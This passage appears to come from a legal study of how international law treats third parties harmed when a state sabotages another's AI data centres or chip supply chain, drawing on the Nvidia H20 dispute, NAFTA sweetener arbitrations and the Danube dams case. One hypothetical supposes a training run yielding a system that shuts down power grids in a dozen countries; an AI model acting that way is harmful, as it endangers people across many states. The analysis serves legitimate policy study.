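The table omits the campus's other tenants. If the altered controls also overheat the neighbouring halls, the bank and the hospital group are in the same position as after a power cut, regardless of who made the controls.

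### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American supplier Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in its H20 AI chip and to hand over supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). TRT World reported that the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. The regulator also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions.

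An Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company's chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. In its statement, the regulator cited experts but gave no technical proof. A proposal that future chips should report their location is also weak evidence about what the H20 could already do.

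The summons was a request for information, and Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law does not normally count a summons as a penalty. But it came about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales, and Daily Sabah's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia’s H20 chips* said the summons had put those sales in doubt. Experts quoted in Ma's (2025) *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* thought a proven backdoor would badly damage Nvidia's business worldwide.

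H20 sales did not recover. Nvidia reported H20 revenue of $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, much of it from before the US government restricted the chip that month, and only about $50 million in the quarter to October. The backdoor accusation cannot explain all of the drop. Nvidia's finance chief blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for orders that never arrived. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

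In the Nvidia dispute, China was regulating products sold in China, which it may generally do unless a trade agreement restricts it. If there was no backdoor, nobody sabotaged anything, and Nvidia lost business because the regulator and Nvidia's customers were suspicious. Any supplier could lose business in the same way after a state sabotages someone else's chips. That loss is probably too remote to support a claim against the state that carried out the sabotage.

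If the United States did secretly order a shutdown function, Nvidia's own government would be the acting state, so Nvidia would not be a third-state supplier. Any claim it had would come mainly from American law. The foreign owners of the chips would have more grounds for complaint.

Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 Nvidia chips and rents 2,000 to a Chinese developer, and the United States then shuts down those 2,000. The developer's training run stops, but the other tenants keep working. As with other Chinese training abroad, Malaysia's claim is stronger than China's. If the United States cannot tell which chips the developer is using and shuts down all 5,000, Malaysia can also cite the other tenants' loss of service.

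If the sales contract disclosed the function, the operator would struggle to complain about its use on the agreed terms. Malaysia might even have approved the import on that basis, which comes closer to consent. If the function was secret, neither the operator nor Malaysia agreed to it.

### The chip chain

Most advanced AI chips depend on companies in several countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make much of the specialised memory they use. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips.

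Modelling of strikes on AI compute suggests that destroying the leading chip and packaging plants early would delay a rival far longer than destroying data centres. It would also be an armed attack, and for many targets the attack would be on a third state's territory. If a state bombed ASML's factory to slow American AI, the Netherlands would have about as clear a claim as international law offers. The ban on force protects it directly, the attack could not be justified as a countermeasure, and the Netherlands would not have to show that the attacker meant to coerce it. South Korea would have the same claim if a state bombed a memory plant there.

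Taiwan's disputed statehood would make it harder for Taiwan to bring a claim, although many lawyers think the ban on force protects a long-established territory with its own government even without general recognition. China says Taiwan is part of China and would treat an attack on Taiwan by anyone else as an attack on itself. TSMC also has factories in Japan, and Japan would face none of these difficulties.

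The other suppliers would have much less to claim. After a strike on a factory in Taiwan, ASML might lose its largest customer, the Korean companies would have no buyer for some of their memory chips, and Nvidia would have fewer chips to sell. These losses could run to many billions of dollars, but they would only be lost business. The Netherlands would have a stronger claim if foreign agents cut a fence at ASML's headquarters than if the strike led to a year of cancelled orders.

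An attack on chip supplies would probably involve third parties more if the target were the United States than if it were China. China has its own chip factories, so a state trying to slow Chinese AI could attack plants there, and foreign equipment makers would lose only future sales. American AI depends more heavily on factories in Asia, so a state that wanted to cut off most of its chips would probably have to attack Taiwan, South Korea or both. It would then face governments and companies that had no part in the original dispute.

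An acting state might argue that a supplier's government is also responsible if it knowingly helps the target state break the law. Under Article 16 of the ILC Articles, that is true only if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. If China broke a treaty limiting AI training that the Netherlands had never joined, supplying the equipment would not make the Netherlands responsible under Article 16. If both had joined, and the Dutch government approved the export knowing what it was for, the acting state would have a real argument for a countermeasure against the Netherlands, but it still could not bomb the factory. A private company's sale is not automatically an act of its government, so the acting state would need to show what the government itself had done.

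Suppliers' governments can also cut off a customer. Unless a trade or supply agreement forbids it, a state is generally free to refuse an export, and the Dutch government has never let ASML send its most advanced machines to China. Israel tried to get suppliers' governments to help with Osirak. According to Ford's record, Israeli diplomats began asking France in 1977 to supply a less enriched fuel, and France replied that the fuel was untested. In 1980 Israel's ambassador in Bonn asked the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, to intervene with the French, and Schmidt declined. Such a refusal does not give the requesting state a legal claim against the supplier's government.

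## Countermeasures and the rights of foreign companies: Mexico's sweetener tax

In the International Law Commission's example, a countermeasure bankrupts a company, and the company has no claim because it has lost an interest rather than a right. When American companies sued Mexico in the 2000s over a tax on soft drinks, Mexico similarly argued that they could not complain because the tax was a countermeasure against the United States. Three tribunals rejected this defence, but they disagreed about whether the companies had rights of their own. That disagreement affects who can object when a state disables a shared data centre.

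### A tax on corn syrup

High-fructose corn syrup is a liquid sweetener that is generally cheaper than sugar. After the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994, American companies invested heavily in producing and selling it in Mexico, where it replaced much of the cane sugar in soft drinks. Mexican sugar producers wanted to sell their surplus in the United States, but the two governments disagreed about how much sugar Mexico could export duty-free. *Award* (2007), the decision in the *Archer Daniels Midland* case, reports that in 2000 Mexico put its surplus at about 500,000 tons and the United States agreed to admit 116,000. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body, issued the decision and administered all three arbitrations.

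Mexico asked for a NAFTA panel to settle its sugar dispute with the United States. The panel was never formed, and Mexico accused the United States of blocking it. In January 2002 Mexico introduced a 20% tax on soft drinks containing any sweetener other than cane sugar. Bottlers went back to sugar, and Corn Products International had to close one of its Mexican plants, as ICSID's *Decision on Responsibility* (2008) records. Mexico repealed the tax five years later, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

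Chapter 11 of NAFTA let an investor from one member country take another member to arbitration over the treatment of its investment. Archer Daniels Midland and an American subsidiary of Tate & Lyle sued Mexico jointly, Corn Products and Cargill sued separately, and all of them won. UNCTAD's *ADM v. Mexico* lists an award of $33.5 million for the joint claim. Corn Products' tribunal later awarded it about $58 million, and ICSID's *Award* (2009) records $77.3 million plus interest for Cargill.

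### Why the defence failed each time

The *Archer Daniels Midland* tribunal accepted that a countermeasure against the United States could in principle defeat the companies' claims. But a countermeasure has to be an attempt to make the other state comply with its obligations, and the evidence suggested that Mexico mainly wanted to protect its sugar industry. The record of the debate in Mexico's Congress mentioned the dispute with the United States only once, briefly, and Mexico's Supreme Court had concluded that Congress meant to protect sugar producers. The tribunal accepted that a tax could have both purposes, but it expected substantial evidence from the time Mexico adopted the tax, and Mexico had very little.

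A state that sabotages a rival's AI project could have the same problem. If its internal papers discuss only how to keep its lead in AI, it will struggle to show later that it was responding to an earlier wrong. Secret sabotage would also be hard to reconcile with Article 52 of the ILC Articles, which *Countermeasures* reprints. Under that article, a state must first call on the other to comply, give notice of its countermeasure and offer to negotiate. If it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights, it may skip the notice and the offer, but not the demand. The Commission had in mind temporary asset freezes, which are quite unlike an anonymous power cut.

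Without ruling on Mexico's motives, the *Corn Products* tribunal held that the companies had rights of their own, so a wrong by the United States could not excuse Mexico's conduct towards them. It added that Mexico would have lost anyway, because the tribunal had no power to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA. Mexico argued that it was enough to genuinely believe it had a good case. The tribunal disagreed, calling an earlier breach "an absolute precondition" for a countermeasure, and Mexico had the burden of proving that breach.

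This is a practical problem for an acting state too. If a tenant found a tribunal that could hear its claim, the target state would probably not be a party. The tribunal might then be unable to decide whether the target had acted wrongfully, and the acting state's defence would fail for lack of proof. Mexico asked all three tribunals to wait until it had settled its dispute with the United States. The *Corn Products* tribunal considered that impracticable, and noted that the dispute was still unresolved more than a year after its hearings.

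The defence also damaged Mexico's case on the main claim against it, that it had treated American companies worse than Mexican ones. James Crawford, who had guided the ILC Articles to completion, told the tribunal as counsel for Mexico that "the model countermeasure is one that causes pain". By arguing that the tax was meant to hurt the United States, Mexico came close to admitting that it had singled out the syrup producers because of their American links.

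In *Cargill* the tribunal assumed for the sake of argument that the tax was a lawful countermeasure against the United States. It held that this made no difference because the claimant was Cargill, not the United States.

### Whether the companies had rights of their own

Mexico argued that in NAFTA each of the three governments promised the other two that it would treat their investors properly, so an investor that goes to arbitration enforces its home state's right. On this view, if the home state has broken the law first, the investor is in no better position than its government.

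Most of the *Archer Daniels Midland* tribunal agreed, although it thought investors did own the right to start an arbitration. Its best evidence was that Canada, Mexico and the United States had each told courts or tribunals in other cases that they owed the investment obligations to one another and not to investors. When every party to a treaty agrees on what it means, a tribunal needs a good reason to read it differently. There is also a practical argument. Countermeasures nearly always work by hurting the other state's companies, and a wronged state would lose much of its leverage if each company could sue for damages.

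One argument that investors hold rights of their own is that they control the claim. Under Chapter 11, the investor decides whether to sue, chooses its arguments and keeps the money. It can proceed even if its government objects. In *GAMI*, an earlier NAFTA case, the United States argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over some of an American investor's claims, but the tribunal heard them anyway. The *Corn Products* tribunal found it counterintuitive that a company could sue in its own name and for its own benefit to enforce rights that belonged wholly to someone else. The *Cargill* tribunal added that Mexico was confusing the source of a right with its holder. Under national law, for example, people hold their rights even though parliaments created most of them.

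The argument for independent rights is stronger because it explains how the system works in practice, but it does not fully resolve the point about the three governments. The ICSID tribunal in *Corn Products* considered state practice in disputes over sugar, wheat and trucking, in which the governments had not addressed investors' claims at all. It did not discuss in the same detail the governments' statements about whom they owed the obligations to. As for leverage, the *Cargill* tribunal observed that a state can usually choose a different countermeasure.

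For most outsiders in a data-centre case, both theories lead to the same result. The syrup producers were American and Mexico was accusing the United States, so it mattered whether the rights belonged to the producers or to the United States. If the acting state breaches a treaty that protects a bank from an uninvolved country, the right belongs either to the bank or to its home government, and neither did anything wrong. An earlier wrong by the target state therefore does not excuse the breach under either theory.

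The two theories give different results for companies from the target state. Suppose a retailer from that state rents servers next to the AI developer's and is protected by a treaty with the acting state. On the *Archer Daniels Midland* view, a valid countermeasure defeats the retailer's claim, even though the retailer, like the bank, had nothing to do with the AI project. On the other view, the retailer can still recover.

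### Whether outsiders' losses make sabotage disproportionate

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the earlier wrong was and what rights are involved. The ICSID tribunal in *Archer Daniels Midland* compared kinds of obligation instead of sums of money, and decided that the tax failed this test. The United States had allegedly broken rules on trade and on settling disputes between states. Mexico responded by breaking rules that protect private investors, although it could have put pressure on the United States in other ways.

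Part of this reasoning repeats the finding about motive. The tribunal had already decided that Mexico was not trying to make the United States comply, so it naturally found that the tax was not a suitable way to do so. The rest is useful to outsiders because the tribunal gave weight to the investors' position even though it had held that they had no substantive rights. This suggests that a loss can count towards proportionality even when it is not enough to support a claim.

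It is less clear that losses outside the two disputing states count. In its commentary on Article 51, the Commission accepted that the position of other affected states may be relevant, but it did not require anyone to consider that position and did not mention foreign companies. The commentary relies partly on a 1978 arbitration about air services, in which the United States had threatened to block some Air France flights because France was restricting Pan Am. The tribunal considered the losses of the two countries' own airlines and the importance of the principle in dispute. So the bank's losses are most likely to count if its home country suffers as well, for example because card payments fail nationwide.

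If outsiders' losses count, the target state may benefit most. Suppose it hacks one of the acting state's government networks and causes $50 million of damage. The acting state responds by cutting the power to the campus, which costs the AI developer $40 million and the other tenants $300 million. If a tribunal considers only the two states, $40 million in response to $50 million seems commensurate. If it adds the other tenants' losses, the harm totals $340 million and the response is probably excessive, although the tribunal would also consider how serious the hack was.

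The countermeasure would then be unlawful towards the target state, which could claim reparation for the developer's $40 million loss. The other tenants' losses would be the reason for that ruling, but it would give those tenants no new claim.

### Which tenants hold a right

Under the *Corn Products* approach, a treaty gives a company rights if its text shows that the states intended it to. More generally, an outsider needs a rule that binds the acting state and protects somebody in the outsider's position. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice applied the distinction between rights and interests to shareholders. A state that infringes only a company's rights is not responsible to the shareholders, even if their shares become worthless.

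| Tenant or user | Right against the acting state | Who could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign company renting computing time | Usually none | Its home state, if that state has a claim of its own |
| Foreign company with its own servers in the hall | Arguable, if the sabotage destroys them | Its home state |
| Company with an investment treaty | Only if the treaty binds the acting state and covers that place | The company |
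| Patient or other individual | Depends on whether human rights duties apply abroad | The individual, if a court has jurisdiction |
| Foreign government | Probably, if the outage stops government work | That government |
| United Nations agency | Yes, if the acting state has joined the 1946 convention on UN immunities | The UN |

### Ordinary customers

Like Amazon's customers in the Gulf, a start-up that rents servers has a contract only with the cloud operator, and it mostly loses business when the servers are sabotaged. In the *Oscar Chinn* case of 1934, a British boat owner in the Belgian Congo lost his trade after Belgium made a competing company cut its prices. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that having customers and a chance of profit was not a vested right. The start-up would have difficulty showing that its case was different.

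It might rely instead on an arbitration between Norway and the United States. During the First World War, the United States requisitioned ships that American yards were building for Norwegian buyers. The tribunal held in 1922 that the United States had also taken the buyers' contracts and had to pay for them. So a contract can be property that international law protects. But the United States took the ships for its own use, whereas a saboteur does not want the start-up's servers, and the start-up's contract fails as a side effect. The Norwegian case would help a tenant more if a government took over a data centre and used its machines.

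### Foreign investors

Mexico both took the measure and hosted the companies' investments, so NAFTA bound it directly. A state that sabotages a data center, by contrast, normally acts in another country, where its own investment treaties seldom apply, as with Iran and the servers in Dubai. If the data center is in Malaysia, the treaty that protects a foreign bank there will usually be with Malaysia, not with the state responsible for the sabotage.

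There are exceptions. If a state shut down a data centre at home to stop a foreign developer that rents machines there, other foreign tenants could be in much the same position as Corn Products. An investment treaty might also apply if the acting state took control of the territory where the data centre is. After Russia annexed Crimea, several tribunals held that Russia's investment treaty with Ukraine protected Ukrainian companies there.

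A tenant would still have to show that it had made an investment. A bank that has installed its own servers in a leased hall has a fairly good case. A company that pays for computing time by the hour has probably only bought a service.

Investors may also have a claim against the host state. Many treaties require "full protection and security", which generally means that the host must take reasonable care to protect investments from violence by others. Some tribunals apply this duty only to physical harm. A host could be liable if it ignored a specific warning about a bomb in a data centre, but probably not if it failed to detect a skilled cyber operation, because the duty does not require it to prevent every attack.

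### Patients and other individuals

Article 50(1)(b) keeps a state's human rights duties in force during a countermeasure, but it creates no new ones. It therefore protects patients in another country only if the acting state's duties extend to them.

Governments disagree about whether they have human rights duties to people abroad. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people within a state's territory "and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads these as two separate requirements and concludes that it generally has no duties under the covenant to people abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee takes a much wider view. In 2018 it said that the right to life also covers people outside a state's territory if the state's activities affect their lives in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. Patients in a hospital that loses its records would often fit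 this description. The committee's view is influential but not binding, and several governments objected to it.

The European Court of Human Rights has moved slowly in the same direction. In 2001 it rejected a case about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade, because bombing people did not bring them within the attackers' jurisdiction. In 2023 it held that Britain owed privacy duties to two men living abroad, because British agencies had intercepted and searched their messages in Britain. Disabling a foreign hospital by hacking it from home looks similar to the 2023 case, except that the harm happens abroad. In 2025 the court held Russia responsible for attacks on people in parts of Ukraine that it did not control. But the court stressed the scale and planning of the invasion, so it might not extend that ruling to a single power cut.

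If the duty does apply, only serious harm is likely to breach it. The Commission referred to the rights that states may not suspend even in an emergency, such as the right to life. It also cited a UN committee on economic sanctions, which distinguished pressure on a country's leaders from "collateral infliction of suffering upon the most vulnerable groups". The duty would clearly cover a patient's death caused by a hospital losing its records, but not two days without card payments. Stopping a country's welfare payments for months could be serious enough.

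The *Corn Products* tribunal read Article 50 as allowing an act that breaches human rights to remain a valid countermeasure for other obligations owed to the target state. So if the outage killed patients, the acting state could be responsible for their deaths but still be excused for breaching the target state's sovereignty, provided the countermeasure met the other conditions, including proportionality.

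### Foreign governments and data embassies

Some governments keep copies of important records on servers abroad. Estonia stores copies of its records, including its land, population and company registers, in a data centre run by the Luxembourg state, so that it can go on governing if an attack disables its systems at home. The arrangement is often called a data embassy, but no diplomats work there and the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not clearly cover it, so the two governments signed a separate treaty in June 2017.

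Under the 2017 treaty, Luxembourg treats the premises as inviolable. Its officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and its authorities may not search or seize what is inside. These protections are strong against Luxembourg's police and courts, but the treaty binds only Estonia and Luxembourg. If another state cuts the power to the building to stop an AI developer in the next hall, Estonia cannot accuse that state of breaking the treaty.

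General rules of immunity might give Estonia some further protection. Customary law protects property that a state uses for government purposes from foreign courts and bailiffs, but this rule is much harder to apply to sabotage, which is not a legal process. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations is more promising, because it makes a diplomatic mission's archives inviolable "wherever they may be". That would cover only embassy files that Estonia stored on the same machines, not its land register. Almost every state has joined the Convention, and lawyers can argue that this duty binds all of them, not only the state that hosts the mission. Article 50(2)(b) of the ILC Articles would then prevent any countermeasure from overriding it.

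Timor-Leste made a broader claim after Australian agents seized papers and data from its lawyer's office in Canberra in 2013. It argued that a state's documents are inviolable even on foreign soil. In an interim order, the International Court of Justice told Australia to keep the material sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. The order concerned a state's right to prepare its case in private. Australia later returned the material, so the court never decided whether a state's documents are inviolable abroad.

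Estonia's best argument is probably that the sabotage interfered with inherently governmental functions and so breached its sovereignty, wherever the servers are. The strength of the claim would depend on whether the original registers in Tallinn were working at the time. If they were, losing the copies for two days would stop very little. If somebody had already disabled the originals and Estonia was running on the copies, the same outage could stop it registering births or paying pensions.

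Gulf states have tried to attract foreign data with similar promises. A 2018 Bahraini decree puts data that foreign customers store in Bahrain's data centres under the law and courts of the customers' own countries. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. It would let a foreign government operate a data centre in the kingdom under that government's own law, with privileges and immunities agreed between the two governments. Other arrangements in the draft would put companies' data centres, or their customers' data, under a foreign country's law.

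These laws deal with the risk that the host country's authorities might demand the data. They do not protect the data from a third country, and Bahrain's decree did not protect Amazon's customers when Iran attacked. A foreign government that did not share a building with an AI developer would at least be less likely to lose its servers in an attack on that developer.

The United Nations has better protection than Estonia. Under a 1946 convention, its property is immune from search, seizure and "any other form of interference" by governments, wherever it is and whoever holds it. Most states have joined, including the United States and China. If a UN agency had its own servers on the campus, an acting state that had joined would owe a duty directly to the UN. Lawyers could still argue about whether the convention covers accidental damage or rented machines. *Countermeasures* makes the related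 point that a state cannot retaliate against officials of an international organisation, because that would breach a duty owed to the organisation rather than to the state that wronged it.

### How a customer's own state could claim

A company that cannot sue the acting state can ask its own government to bring a claim for the injury, which is called diplomatic protection. The government still has to show that the acting state broke an international obligation in its treatment of the company, so diplomatic protection does not help a start-up that lost business but whose rights were not infringed.

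A company's nationality determines which government may claim on its behalf, and is normally that of the country where it is incorporated. In *Barcelona Traction*, Belgium could not claim for the Belgian shareholders of a Canadian company, because the injury was to the company and only Canada could claim on its behalf. If the bank on the campus is a Dutch company whose shareholders are mostly British, the claim belongs to the Netherlands.

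The Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection also require the company to keep the same nationality from the injury until its government formally presents the claim. Some tribunals have required this for longer. In *Loewen* (2003), a Canadian funeral company reorganised itself as an American business while it was suing the United States under NAFTA, and the tribunal dismissed its claims. A start-up that sells itself to a foreign buyer after the outage could also lose its protection.

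Normally the company must first try the courts of the state it accuses. That could mean asking judges to rule on a secret operation by their own government. But the 2006 articles make an exception when the injured person had no relevant connection with that state at the time of the injury. The bank rented servers in one country and lost them because of a decision made in another, so it would have a good case for going straight to its own government.

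The bank's government could also claim for its own injury, for instance if the outage disrupted payments across the country and the government regards that as a breach of its sovereignty. The rule about local courts does not apply to such a claim. In the 1978 air services case, the tribunal let the United States proceed even though Pan Am had not exhausted its remedies in France, because France owed the duty to the United States.

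The retailer from the target state faces an additional obstacle if it has no treaty right of its own, because its government cannot win a claim on its behalf over a valid countermeasure. The ICSID tribunal in *Cargill* protected the investor's own claim, but agreed that the claim would have failed if the United States had brought it and the tax had been a lawful countermeasure.

The government decides whether to claim. It may decline because it wants good relations with the acting state, or because it carries out similar operations itself. If it claims and wins, the 2006 articles recommend, but do not require, that it pass the compensation on to the company.

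## Necessity and the interests of other states: the Danube dams case

Unlike a countermeasure, a plea of necessity can excuse the breach of an obligation owed to a state that has done no wrong. If the plea succeeds, the host state or the home government of an affected bank cannot treat the sabotage as a wrong, even if its own people have lost their payments or hospital records.

Germany used the idea this way in August 1914, when it invaded Luxembourg and Belgium to attack France. The German chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. The International Law Commission calls this perhaps the classic abuse of the plea, in a commentary that the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reprints.

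The same commentary describes a more sympathetic case. In 1967 a Liberian oil tanker, the *Torrey Canyon*, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. Britain offered no legal justification, so the incident is weak evidence of what the law allows. It also differs from sabotage of a shared data centre, because the tanker was the source of the danger, while the bank's servers are only next to the source.

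A state can plead necessity under Article 25 only if it faces a grave and imminent peril, has no other way to avert it, and does not seriously impair others' essential interests. The plea also fails if the state contributed substantially to the emergency, or if the obligation it broke rules out necessity. Armed attacks fall under the rules on the use of force, so the plea matters mainly for cyber operations and other sabotage short of an armed attack.

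### What Hungary abandoned

The leading case on these conditions arose from a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube for electricity, navigation and flood control. The main power station, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, was to run mostly at peak demand. A dam at Nagymaros in Hungary would even out the resulting surges in the river.

Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in May 1989. In July it suspended preparations to close the riverbed at Dunakiliti, where another dam was to divert water towards Gabčíkovo, and in October it abandoned Nagymaros. It feared that the dam system would destroy the wildlife of the river and its flood plain and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's drinking water.

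Czechoslovakia suffered the immediate harm. By then the Gabčíkovo dam was 85% complete and much of the canal feeding it was finished. The International Court of Justice accepted that leaving the system unused would have meant considerable financial losses and possibly serious environmental problems. In 1992 Czechoslovakia instead dammed the river on its own territory and diverted most of the water. *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the Court's press release on the judgment, records that Hungary and Slovakia, which had by then taken Czechoslovakia's place in the case, had both broken the law and had to compensate each other.

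Hungary relied on what it called a state of ecological necessity. It also accused Czechoslovakia of earlier breaches, but in the end it did not offer them as a separate justification.

### Why the plea failed

The International Court of Justice accepted that necessity is part of customary law and readily treated Hungary's environment as an essential interest, but it rejected the plea because Hungary did not meet other conditions.

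Hungary could not establish the peril it claimed. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had found the risk of building the dams unacceptable, but had added that nobody could be certain the harm would follow. The Court held that serious uncertainty is not enough to establish a peril. A distant danger can still be "imminent", but only if it is already clear that it is certain to happen.

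Hungary also had other options. It could have put gravel into the river below Nagymaros to counter erosion, or it could have purified river water for Budapest. The Court did not regard the higher cost of these options as an excuse.

Finally, Hungary had helped to create the situation. It had signed the treaty after many technical studies, asked in 1983 for the work to go more slowly, agreed in February 1989 to speed it up, and stopped work three months later. The Court said that because of this conduct, Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if the necessity had been genuine.

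Given these findings, the Court did not need to decide whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. The leading case therefore leaves open the condition that third states would rely on most. Hungary conceded that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded, but one state's concession does not settle whether the law requires payment.

### Whose interests count

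Article 25(1)(b) rules out the plea if the act would "seriously impair an essential interest" of the state or states to which the acting state owed the duty it broke, or of "the international community as a whole".

The Commission did not define "essential interest" because it thought the meaning depended on the circumstances. The state's survival need not be at stake. Roberto Ago, who led the Commission's early work on the Articles, included the ability to keep essential services running. The test uses the phrase for both the interest the acting state is protecting and the interests it must not damage, and it would be hard to defend a wider meaning for the first than for the second. A state that would break the law to keep its own banks open, for example, can hardly deny that another country's banks are essential to that country.

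"Seriously impair" has no definition either. Sensible measures would be how many people lose the service, for how long, and whether they have another way to get it. The interest has to be the state's, so a start-up could go bankrupt without affecting the plea.

Limiting the test to the interests of states that are owed a duty has an odd result. Suppose the campus is in Malaysia and the power cut also stops a small country's payment system. The acting state has breached Malaysia's sovereignty. If it broke no duty to the small country, that country's loss does not count against the plea on the wording of Article 25, because the plea is directed at Malaysia. If it did, a tribunal would have to test the plea separately for each state, and necessity might excuse the act towards Malaysia but not towards the small country.

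The small country could still argue that the international community's interests were at stake. Disruption to one country's card payments probably would not qualify, but the loss of a cloud region that hospitals and banks in twenty countries depend on might well. If it did, the plea of necessity would fail against every state, including Malaysia.

The Commission added the international community to this condition after 1980. The draft that the Court applied to the Danube dams mentioned only the state to which the duty was owed. That draft also required the acting state to be protecting an essential interest of its own, which the final text does not. The Commission explains in the United Nations volume that the interest being protected may belong to the international community as a whole, which helps a state that claims to be acting for everyone.

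### Whether a grave enough peril outweighs the harm

The wording of Article 25 suggests that the plea fails if the sabotage seriously impairs another state's essential interest, whatever the acting state was trying to prevent. But the Commission's commentary frames the condition as a comparison: the interest relied on must "outweigh all other considerations", on a reasonable assessment of the competing interests. One investment tribunal, in *LG&E v. Argentina*, similarly asked whether the interest sacrificed was less important than the one preserved.

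Suppose the acting state has solid proof that a training run will, within days, produce a system that will shut down electricity grids in a dozen countries. The only way to stop it is to cut the power to the campus, which will also stop the small country's payment system for two weeks and breach a duty the acting state owes that country. If serious impairment of another state's interests is a fixed limit, the plea of necessity fails against the small country, provided that two weeks without payments counts as serious. If the interests are weighed against each other, the plea probably succeeds, since a dozen grids matter more than one payment system.

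The fixed limit has better legal support. The Court described the conditions as cumulative, so a very strong showing of peril should not make up for failing the condition on harm. The authority for weighing is also weaker than it appears. The Commission's footnote cites the dams judgment as affirming the need to consider the other state's interests, but in the cited paragraph the Court said it did not need to consider whether Hungary had seriously impaired them.

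A fixed limit could require a state to accept a disaster in a dozen countries to spare one small country two weeks without card payments. But a state that thinks the danger is great enough can still breach the limit, accept that it has wronged the small country, and make full reparation. That seems tolerable, and arguably fairer than treating the small country as if it had not been wronged. A court might also avoid the problem by finding that a two-week outage was not "serious" compared with what it prevented, which would bring back some weighing of interests.

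Weighing can also apply alongside the limit, so that each protects a third state. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity*, a legal reference page, lists both as requirements: the acting state must balance its action against the interests of others, and it must not seriously impair their essential interests.

### What governments have said about cyber operations

The Cyber Law Toolkit collects statements from eight governments that accept the plea of necessity in cyberspace, at least in principle. Seven are European and the eighth is Japan's. The list does not include the United States, China or Britain, so it offers little evidence of the views of the states most likely to be involved in AI sabotage.

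Norway's statement is the most useful to an acting state. Norway says that if someone is using infrastructure in a third country for an unlawful cyber operation, the injured state may under certain conditions disrupt that operation, even if doing so violates the third country's sovereignty. But Norway was describing servers already being used in an attack. A training run is not an attack, so the acting state would have to establish the peril in some other way.

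The Netherlands gives the clearest list of essential interests, saying that the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system "certainly" qualify. It adds that mere inconvenience does not create a situation of necessity, although the damage need not be physical. Severe shocks to financial markets might be enough.

Germany judges whether an interest is essential partly by how important the infrastructure is to the state as a whole and partly by the type of harm. It considers protecting citizens from serious physical harm an essential interest whatever the target. Large-scale loss of function can also create a grave peril, even if no one is injured. The more important the interest is to the basic functioning of the state, the less grave the peril has to be.

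These governments were mainly explaining when they might plead necessity themselves. Since the rule also protects other states' essential interests, their statements also suggest which outages abroad they would have to avoid causing. The Netherlands has said that banking is essential, so it would struggle to argue that another country's banking system is not.

Four of the statements also bear on the choice between a fixed limit and weighing the interests involved. The Czech Republic allows the plea only if the act would not seriously impair another state's essential interests, and France says that its measures would not seriously harm a vital interest of the state concerned. The Netherlands sets the same condition, but one sentence of its statement omits the word "serious", which would rule out any interference with such interests. None of these three makes an exception for an especially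 grave peril. Norway speaks of obligations "of lesser weight or urgency", which sounds more like a comparison. Sweden and Switzerland stress how narrow the plea is, and Japan only refers to the conditions in Article 25.

### A chatbot, a payment system and a hospital

Whether an outage harms an essential interest depends on which service stops, because cloud computing is not an essential interest in itself. One data hall may host services of very different importance. The table covers cases in which the acting state has breached a duty to the country where people lose the service and has met every other condition for necessity.

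| Outage | With a fixed limit | If a graver peril can outweigh the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer chatbot is down for a week | The plea survives | The plea survives |
| A national payment system is down for two weeks | The plea probably fails | It could succeed if the peril is much worse |
| Hospitals cannot treat emergency patients | The plea fails | It could succeed only to prevent a much greater loss of life, and human rights duties might still exclude it |

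A week without a chatbot is an annoyance for most people, who can use a competitor or do the work themselves. Even having ten million users does not make a chatbot essential. The underlying model could be essential, though, if a government had built its emergency call handling on it and had no backup.

Payments are harder to classify because one bank can fail while the rest of the banking system keeps working. In the earlier example, one foreign bank's failure left 400,000 people unable to use their cards for two days. That would probably seriously impair the state's interest in a country of 600,000 where hardly anyone carries cash, but probably not in a country of 50 million with several other banks and plenty of cash. Several banks may also fail together if they rent from the same cloud region, as three large Emirati banks did after the strikes on Amazon. An acting state that looked at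 each bank separately would underestimate the effect.

Harm to hospitals reaches the threshold sooner. If the hospital group on the campus can switch to paper records and postpone routine appointments for a day, the harm may stay below it. If emergency departments have to turn ambulances away, people may die within hours, and on Germany's approach protecting those people is an essential interest of their state. It should not matter that the hospitals could have paid for a backup elsewhere, because Article 25 has no rule against victims who contributed to the emergency. It only prevents the acting state from pleading necessity if that state contributed.

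Necessity may also be harder to plead when people die. Human rights treaties often have their own rules for emergencies, and in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank, the Court raised but did not answer the question of whether a state could rely on the general plea of necessity as well. If the acting state's human rights duties extend to patients abroad, there would be a strong argument against excusing their deaths on grounds of necessity, because a state may not suspend the right to life even in an emergency.

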